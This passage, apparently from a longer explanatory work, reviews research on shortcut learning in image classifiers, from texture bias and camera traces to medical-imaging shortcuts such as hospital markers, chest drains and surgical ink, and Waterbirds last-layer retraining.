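The texture experiment is as famous as the wolf experiment, and its interpretation has changed more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four standard networks, all of which had recognised the original objects and textures correctly.

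Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Training the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design had not changed, the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

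Texture differs from snow as a cue because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, not the scene. A classifier that relies on elephant skin is still responding to a property of elephants, and would be right about nearly every ordinary photograph of one. It would go wrong on a line drawing of an elephant, or on an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did, and that it often contained pieces of outline. The human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They smoothed away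 fine texture, or cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them to break up the shape. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained in each case.

| | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |

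On these figures, the older network depended most on local shape, meaning the small parts and contours that a fine grid destroys. Modern training removed much of that dependence, and CLIP's results were close to people's.

But by the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the cue. The shuffled tiles also have hard edges that ordinary photographs don't contain. A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the test pictures with great confidence, so they may have been easier for networks in general. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it and can introduce artefacts.

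Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2018 pictures in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that many were hard to interpret and that people often disagreed about which textures they showed. When convolutional networks could give any of their usual labels rather than only the 16 categories, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21% and neither in the remaining three quarters. The famous percentages are based only on answers that matched one of the two cues, so they leave out the many cases where the networks recognised neither.

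Kim and colleagues made new pictures that show either a shape or a texture alone, using 20 categories with an especially distinctive shape or texture. They measured how highly a network ranked the right label for each picture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the 2018 pictures, almost the original figure.

The original measurement has held up, but it is no longer safe to conclude from it that standard networks ignore shape, or that what they call an elephant is just a patch of grey wrinkles. The three studies tested different things. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue a network follows when the two conflict, Burgert and colleagues which cue it can do without, and Kim and colleagues which cue it can use alone. A network might recognise a cat with its fur smoothed away and still output "elephant" when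 elephant skin covers the whole picture. Reliance on texture also varies with the kind of picture. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on satellite and aerial photographs, it depended on texture much more, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have no fixed set of labels and no single training task, so a shortcut in one of them is harder to define. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* started from 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly on standard tests, and looked for errors that a misleading cue could explain. For example, a model might call the weather rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is out. The researchers generated pictures with and without each candidate cue, and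 kept the candidate only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models tested, answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, 50% of those about generated pictures with the misleading cue, and 29% of those about the original photographs. Random guessing would have scored about 41%. o3 scored below that on the original photographs partly because they were all ones that GPT-4o had got wrong, and a related model is likely to make similar errors. The 50% is a fairer measure of o3, which was not one of the three models used to select the cases. But the ordinary questions were about different pictures, so the gap between 85% and 50% may not be due to the cue alone.

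Warning GPT-4o that a picture might contain misleading features, and asking it to describe them before answering, raised its score on the original photographs from 16% to 42%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised the score to 25%. The model therefore had at least some of the information it needed to answer correctly, but the misleading cue had outweighed it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced. But *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) finds that current models still have systematic trouble classifying objects that defy expectation. Most also scored only around 30% on questions about the colours of objects, which ought to be among the easiest things to see. Correlations in the training data probably override what the image shows.

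### Traces of the camera

A well-known horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, which people can see in the pictures. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) describes correlates that people mostly cannot see. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, which depend on the lens setting, the camera model, or how strongly the software compressed the file. These traces help a classifier because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

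To test whether such correlations cause networks to rely on the traces, the researchers created one. They recompressed the ImageNet photographs using 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then trained networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how many pictures had their class's setting. The stronger the link, the more information about compression the networks' internal states carried. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, so the shortcut would have improved the score on an ordinary test. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. The networks seem to have learned to respond to faint pixel-level traces in general.

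The natural correlations in ImageNet are far weaker than the planted ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG settings is 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but the two versions also differ in size and categories, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. A better-controlled comparison used three equally large subsets of LAION, in which the association between a picture's topic and its camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. Networks trained on the subset with the strongest association were consistently the most affected by camera traces.

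Stojnić and colleagues also found the sensitivity in released models, including CLIP. They made ResNet-50 much less sensitive by adding blurred, grey and recoloured copies of the training pictures, which also raised its accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The sensitivity can be useful, since networks trained with strong planted correlations were better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. Nobody yet knows how much the traces distort the output of systems in use.

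Camera traces complicate the question of what "wolf" might represent. If a detector relied on the compression typical of wolf photographs, sorting test pictures by animal and by ground would not reveal it, because that cue comes from how the photograph was taken or saved rather than from the scene.

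## Hospital marks, scanners and chest drains: shortcuts in medical images

An X-ray, like a photograph, carries traces of the machine that took it. These traces are only weakly related to the subject in ordinary photographs, but the relationship can be strong in medical images, because the sickest patients tend to be in certain hospitals and wards, where staff use particular machines. Treatment also adds tubes and wires that show up in later images. A network trained to detect a disease can learn to rely on any of these signs. Most of the best-known cases involve research models that no clinic used. The main exception is a product for examining skin lesions that was already approved for the European market.

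### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays also works at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. The study used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

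The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports also counted mentions of pneumonia as a mere possibility as positive.

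The researchers trained three versions of the same standard network, one on X-rays from the NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both. The table gives each version's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Indiana supplied no training data, so its column is an external test for all three versions.

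| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at the NIH | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images but did much worse on images from either hospital alone.

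### Why sorting by hospital scores well

The explanation lies in where the positive and negative pictures came from.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positives but only 20.1% of the negatives. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs, gives every Mount Sinai picture the same high score and gives every NIH picture the same low score. To find its AUC, we draw one positive and one negative picture at random:

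1. The positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH with probability 0.915 × 0.799, or about 0.731. The rule ranks these pairs correctly.
2. Both pictures come from the same hospital with probability 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799, or about 0.252. The rule gives them equal scores, and a tie counts as half, which adds 0.126.
3. In the remaining pairs, the positive comes from the NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai. The rule gets these wrong, so they add nothing.

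The total is 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images, which came from a fifth of the patients.

The same breakdown explains the score of 0.931. When both pictures in a pair came from the same hospital, the network ranked 80.5% of the Mount Sinai pairs and 73.3% of the NIH pairs correctly. Those pairs make up a quarter of the total and contribute about 0.198 to the AUC. If the network had also ranked every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, its AUC would have been 0.731 + 0.198, or 0.929. The measured score is almost exactly what we would expect from a network that sorts pictures by hospital and then looks for pneumonia within each hospital.

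However, a network could rank Mount Sinai pictures higher because the patients there were sicker. The version trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned how the two hospitals differ, but it still scored 0.862 on the combined pictures. By the same arithmetic, it ranked about 89% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, versus about 98% for the version trained at both. Real differences between the patients may therefore account for much of the advantage.

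The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the combined score had exaggerated how good the network was at finding pneumonia, not because the network had become worse. It did slightly better in Indiana than within either of its training hospitals, and better than the versions trained at one hospital. Indiana had only 39 positive pictures, so its score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

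### Changing the disease rates

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts that differed only in those rates. Every cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The table compares the AUC of a network trained on each cohort with the AUC from sorting by hospital alone, calculated from the rates as above.

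| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was associated with the disease, the better the network scored on new images from the same two hospitals. On images from Indiana, the scores were lower than for the balanced cohort, although the size of the drop is uncertain because there were few positive cases.

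The last row is the strongest evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from. Nearly all the positives in that cohort came from the NIH, so a network that ranked patients only by how sick they looked would have placed many Mount Sinai negatives above them. The trained network still scored 0.849, which suggests that it had learned to favour NIH images.

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each picture came from. It was right for 99.95% of pictures from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95%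 certainty.

Using data from one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

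A network can identify the hospital from an X-ray, so the information was available. The pneumonia network was trained differently and may not have used it. The engineered cohorts are stronger evidence that the pneumonia networks did use it, but they don't show which feature was responsible. It could have been the token, the image processing or something else. To find out, the researchers would have had to change those features in individual X-rays and see whether the pneumonia score changed.

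### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) made changes of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. These groups had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the label perfectly, as snow did in the wolf experiment.

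DeGrave and colleagues examined reconstructed networks, not systems in clinical use. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. The team followed those instructions with many small variations.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on each of two collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other. The first collection combined 408 positives, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negatives from the NIH. The second was meant to be better matched, since its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain. When the networks were tested on the other collection, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing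 scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Performance also dropped for simpler networks, and for the original networks when the researchers counted only positives in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks were using, the team first made attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

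The team then trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they often also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered pictures to the opposite class.

Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative X-ray, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.7% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the X-ray also raised the detector's score, because patients in the positive X-rays tended to be positioned that way.

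The hand edits are better evidence than Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals, because they show that the disease detector itself responds to the marker. But the published figures for the swap come from a single pair of images, so they don't show how much the markers mattered on average.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work in an external test, on X-rays from new hospitals. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at the new hospitals as at the old ones. If more men than women have the disease in both groups of hospitals, a detector that relies partly on sex will do well in both. The patient's position also differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in the two collections, so it could have helped the networks on the external test too.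 The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

### Why a worse score at a new hospital may not mean a shortcut

That conclusion assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop in the external tests. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*. They trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 X-rays, half of them positive, all from one Spanish hospital and taken with the same model of machine. Because the hospital and the machine model were the same for every picture, neither could help predict the label.

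The detector still did worse elsewhere. Its AUC fell by 0.098 at a second hospital with the same model of machine, and by 0.189 on images from another manufacturer's machine at that hospital. On a third machine, whose sensor converts X-rays into brightness differently, it fell by 0.335, and the detector did no better than guessing. Each test set had only 94 images, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

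A network can therefore fail at a new hospital just because the images look unfamiliar, even if it never used the machine as a cue for the disease. It can also pass there while relying on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, so external tests can mislead in both directions.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

Another way to test for shortcuts is to compare patients who are alike in every recorded respect except the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Their models could identify the model of scanner perfectly from the images alone (AUC 1.00) and could predict, less accurately, whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

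The researchers then paired each test picture that showed a fracture with one that did not. They tested the same fracture detector repeatedly, matching the two groups on more variables each time.

| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient variables and hospital variables such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

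When patients with and without fractures were matched on every variable, the detector did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, as a few earlier studies had done, barely revealed the problem. Data about how the hospital had handled the patient, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, which was better than the detector.

The design of the detector made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and processed them with a network trained on everyday photographs. They then reduced the result to ten numbers that summarised the main differences between the X-rays. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fine crack in a bone may hardly have affected any of them, so this detector, like the wolf detector built on an early layer, may have had little chance to learn its target.

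Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a better hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. That model first located the hip joint, cropped the image to it and kept much more detail. It was also trained on about twice as many images, and people had checked more of its labels. The Australian data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the result suggests that a detector can ignore the scanner if its builders make the fracture easy enough to see.

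Badgeley and colleagues think a system that works alone may do better by taking a patient's circumstances into account, but problems arise when a doctor combines its output with other evidence. A doctor who knows that a patient recently fell may treat a high fracture score as independent evidence, when the score partly reflects signs in the image that are associated with falls. In a simulation, treating the score and the patient's details as independent gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 reached by a model that combined the image and those details directly.

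### Chest drains

A scanner or a metal token on the film is associated with a disease such as pneumonia only because of where the images came from. A chest drain is more closely connected to disease because it is a treatment. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Once doctors diagnose it, they often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube appears on the next X-ray.

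*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely copied network trained on the NIH's X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every test image positive for collapsed lung by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one.

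| | AUC for pneumothorax | Share of positive outputs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Patients without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, but the network did badly on the patients who mattered most, those with an untreated pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas one with a drain in place is usually harmless and already known to the patient's doctors.

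The gap does not by itself prove that the network was detecting drains. Collapsed lungs with drains might have been easier to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the labels for these cases were also more accurate. Conflict cases, in which the drain is present without the disease, give better evidence. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks gave pneumothorax higher confidence scores when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. That result is hard to explain unless the drain, or something that comes with it, raises the score.

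A detector that relies on drains might do well at any hospital that treats pneumothorax in the usual way, so an external test might not expose the shortcut. Zech and colleagues had warned the year before that such a detector, used in an emergency department, might miss patients who had just arrived and had no drain yet. The shortcut fails when the detector is used at an earlier stage of care, even within a single hospital. To check for it, testers have to evaluate the detector separately on patients who have not yet been treated.

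The drain is also a harder case for theories of meaning than snow is, because collapsed lungs lead to drains, whereas wolves do not produce snow. An output that tracks drains therefore carries real information about the disease, even outside the training data. But it does not show whether a patient has a collapsed lung that nobody has found, which is what doctors wanted to know.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites a finding that networks can also use heart monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. The cables monitor the patient rather than treat the disease, but they too are there because of staff decisions about the patient's care.

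### Ink on skin lesions

Surgeons often draw on the skin beside a mole they plan to remove, so ink marks result from a doctor's suspicion of disease rather than from treatment for it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how such marks affected a network trained on more than 120,000 close-up pictures of skin lesions and approved as a medical device for the European market.

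The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. They also cropped the marked pictures to little more than the lesion.

| | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

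Since the lesions were the same each time, the ink must have caused most of the extra false alarms. In a clinic, such errors could have led to unnecessary operations. The researchers suggest that the ink had this effect because marked melanomas were common in the training pictures, but they did not test this explanation.

Despite the many false alarms, the AUC fell relatively little, because the network still usually scored marked melanomas above marked harmless moles. The ink seems to have raised scores generally, pushing many harmless moles over the warning threshold, while the lesion's appearance continued to affect the scores.

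*Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same commercial product in ordinary practice at two Australian clinics, on 373 lesions that experienced doctors had already found suspicious. The product detected 72 of 114 melanomas and wrongly flagged 120 of 259 other lesions, with an AUC of about 0.6. The doctors read its score only after the consultation, so it did not influence their decisions.

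These results are far worse than those from the European experiment, but they are not evidence of a shortcut. The study did not examine ink, and the lesions were harder to classify because doctors had already excluded the obviously harmless ones. All the invasive melanomas were thin, at most one millimetre deep, and earlier studies had found that networks do worse on thin melanomas.

### Foundation models for tissue slides

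Developers of many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to particular tasks. If the foundation model picks up traces of the hospital an image came from, every classifier built on it may inherit them.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways, so each medical centre's slides have a characteristic look. All ten models represented the centre strongly, and their internal states generally predicted the centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the results, the centre could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy for all but one model. Biological features outweighed the centre's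 traces in only one of the ten, and only slightly.

This study went further than Zech and colleagues' work on a network that identified hospitals, because it showed that the traces were readable and also led to diagnostic errors. Classifiers built on the models predicted the wrong cancer type when a slide resembled slides of other cancers from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Standardising the colours of the slides and adjusting the models' internal states reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

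Chest X-ray models have kept the older shortcuts too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that several CLIP-type models showed a gap between patients with and without drains, similar to the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. It also cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no network design consistently handled a change of source, and the data mattered more than the design. Drains were still common enough in public data for *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) to use them as a realistic test of methods for controlling what a network relies on. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits real X-rays, suggests that networks trained to report many diseases also use signs of one disease as evidence for another.

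### Answering without the picture

Medical vision-language models can also learn shortcuts from the question, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't receive. If most questions about a certain finding have the answer "yes", a model can do well by answering "yes" to all of them and ignoring the X-ray.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The researchers kept each question but replaced the X-ray with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, so a model that read the image properly should have changed its answer.

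One model answered "yes" whatever the picture showed. Another changed its answers, but the changes did not match those in the correct answers. Four models used the picture, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A medical model that saw only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that also saw the pictures.

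Tests on tissue slides gave similar results. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that many models, including leading commercial ones, kept much of their accuracy when the researchers removed the image. Models built for pathology did not consistently gain more from the slide than general models did. Some of the accuracy without images may come from medical knowledge rather than flawed questions, since a well-informed person could also guess some answers from the wording.

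In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) varied the patient history that accompanied an image and found that irrelevant reports strongly influenced the models' decisions. When the text and the image disagreed, the models usually followed the text. Small changes in the wording of a request could also make a model reverse an answer it had got right from the image. In these cases, a diagnosis that appears to describe the image may depend mainly on the accompanying text.

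## Does the detector respond to either cue or only to the proxy?

A detector's responses to the two conflict cases, a husky on snow and a wolf on grass, determine its response profile. In the ink experiment on skin lesions, the commercial product was closer to a disjunctive profile than to a proxy profile, because it caught nearly all the melanomas without ink and also flagged many more harmless moles once they were marked.

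However, most detectors compute a score and output the label when the score passes a threshold, so the profile depends on the threshold as well as on what the network has learned.

### How a threshold changes the profile

Suppose a detector's score is 0.6 × wolf + 1 × snow, where wolf and snow are each 1 if present in the picture and 0 if not. The table shows the detector's output at three thresholds.

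| Photograph | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 1.6 | fires | fires | fires |
| Husky on snow | 1.0 | fires | fires | silent |
| Wolf on grass | 0.6 | fires | silent | silent |
| Husky on grass | 0 | silent | silent | silent |
| Response profile | | disjunctive | proxy | conjunctive |

An operator worried about missing wolves might lower the detector's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Without being retrained, the detector would then respond to wolves or snow instead of only to snow. If an output meant whatever triggers it, lowering the threshold would also change what the output "wolf" means.

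No threshold gives this detector a target profile. A husky on snow scores higher than a wolf on grass, so any threshold low enough to catch the wolf also catches the husky. If the weights were swapped, to 1 for the wolf and 0.6 for the snow, a threshold of 0.8 would give a target profile. But snow would still add to the score, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would fire on huskies on snow. A detector can therefore have a target profile at one threshold even though the background affects its score.

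All three thresholds give perfect accuracy on wolves on snow and huskies on grass, so only the conflict cases, wolves on grass and huskies on snow, can distinguish them. With equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, accuracy is 75% at thresholds of 0.5 and 1.2, and 50% at 0.8. The AUC is 0.75 at all three, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the pictures. A study that reports only an AUC therefore doesn't show which profile the detector has in use.

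Real scores also vary among pictures of the same kind. If the scores in each row of the table followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would fire on about 79% of huskies on snow and 21% of wolves on grass. Testing only one photograph of each kind could easily suggest the wrong profile.

### The Waterbirds test

Waterbirds is a collection of composite pictures used to measure how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the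 test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each of the four groups after ordinary training. The table shows their figures converted into the share of test pictures the network labelled "waterbird", which gives the response profile of that output.

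| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures labelled "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 13.5% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.4% |

Replacing a landbird with a waterbird raised the share by 72 percentage points on land and 83 on water. Replacing land with water raised it by 13 points for landbirds and 24 for waterbirds. The output depended on the bird much more than on the background, so this network had an imperfect target profile, even though Waterbirds is a standard test for shortcuts.

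Other networks trained on the same pictures behaved differently. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions in the training set. When they stopped after one pass through the training data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as it usually is, that network almost never output "waterbird" unless the picture contained water.

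The average hides these differences because it weights each group by its share of the training pictures. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those pictures, so a network that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network trained on Waterbirds adds up evidence much as the wolf detector in the example does. For each test picture, they gave the network the complete picture, the bird on plain grey, and the background with no bird. The bird and background scores added up to roughly the score for the complete picture. The pneumonia network that sorted X-rays by hospital, but also ranked patients fairly well within each hospital, may have combined its cues similarly.

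### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of such a network receives a list of numbers, called features, from the earlier layers. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network could therefore rely on the background because the earlier layers failed to learn features of the bird, or because the last layer gives the background features too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by training networks on three versions of Waterbirds and testing them with and without backgrounds.

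| Training pictures in which bird and background agree | Worst-group accuracy, complete pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without conflict cases classified birds on a grey background about as well as the other networks did. Its errors on complete pictures occurred because the background influenced its output more than the bird did.

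The researchers then kept the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% by training the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. In the wolf example, fitting a new last layer would be like changing the weights from 0.6 and 1 to, say, 1 and 0.1. When Le and colleagues repeated the procedure, the effect of changing the background fell to about 3 points for waterbirds and 4 for landbirds.

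With the new layer, average accuracy on data like the training data fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. As with the classifier of online posts, the version that relied more on the shortcut would have scored higher on an ordinary test.

The background isn't always the misleading cue, either. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the spurious correlate. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, because the network relied partly on the bird. A general preference for large areas of scenery doesn't easily explain this result.

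### Where the knowledge of birds came from

All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%, close to chance for two labels. When they kept the ImageNet features and trained only a new last layer, worst-group accuracy reached 88.7%. The networks' features for recognizing birds therefore seem to have come mostly from ImageNet. Waterbirds, with 4,795 training pictures, is probably too small for a network to learn many such features from it.

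Pretraining mattered less on a much larger set of celebrity photographs, where the target was hair colour, which correlated with gender. In a network trained from scratch on these photographs, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

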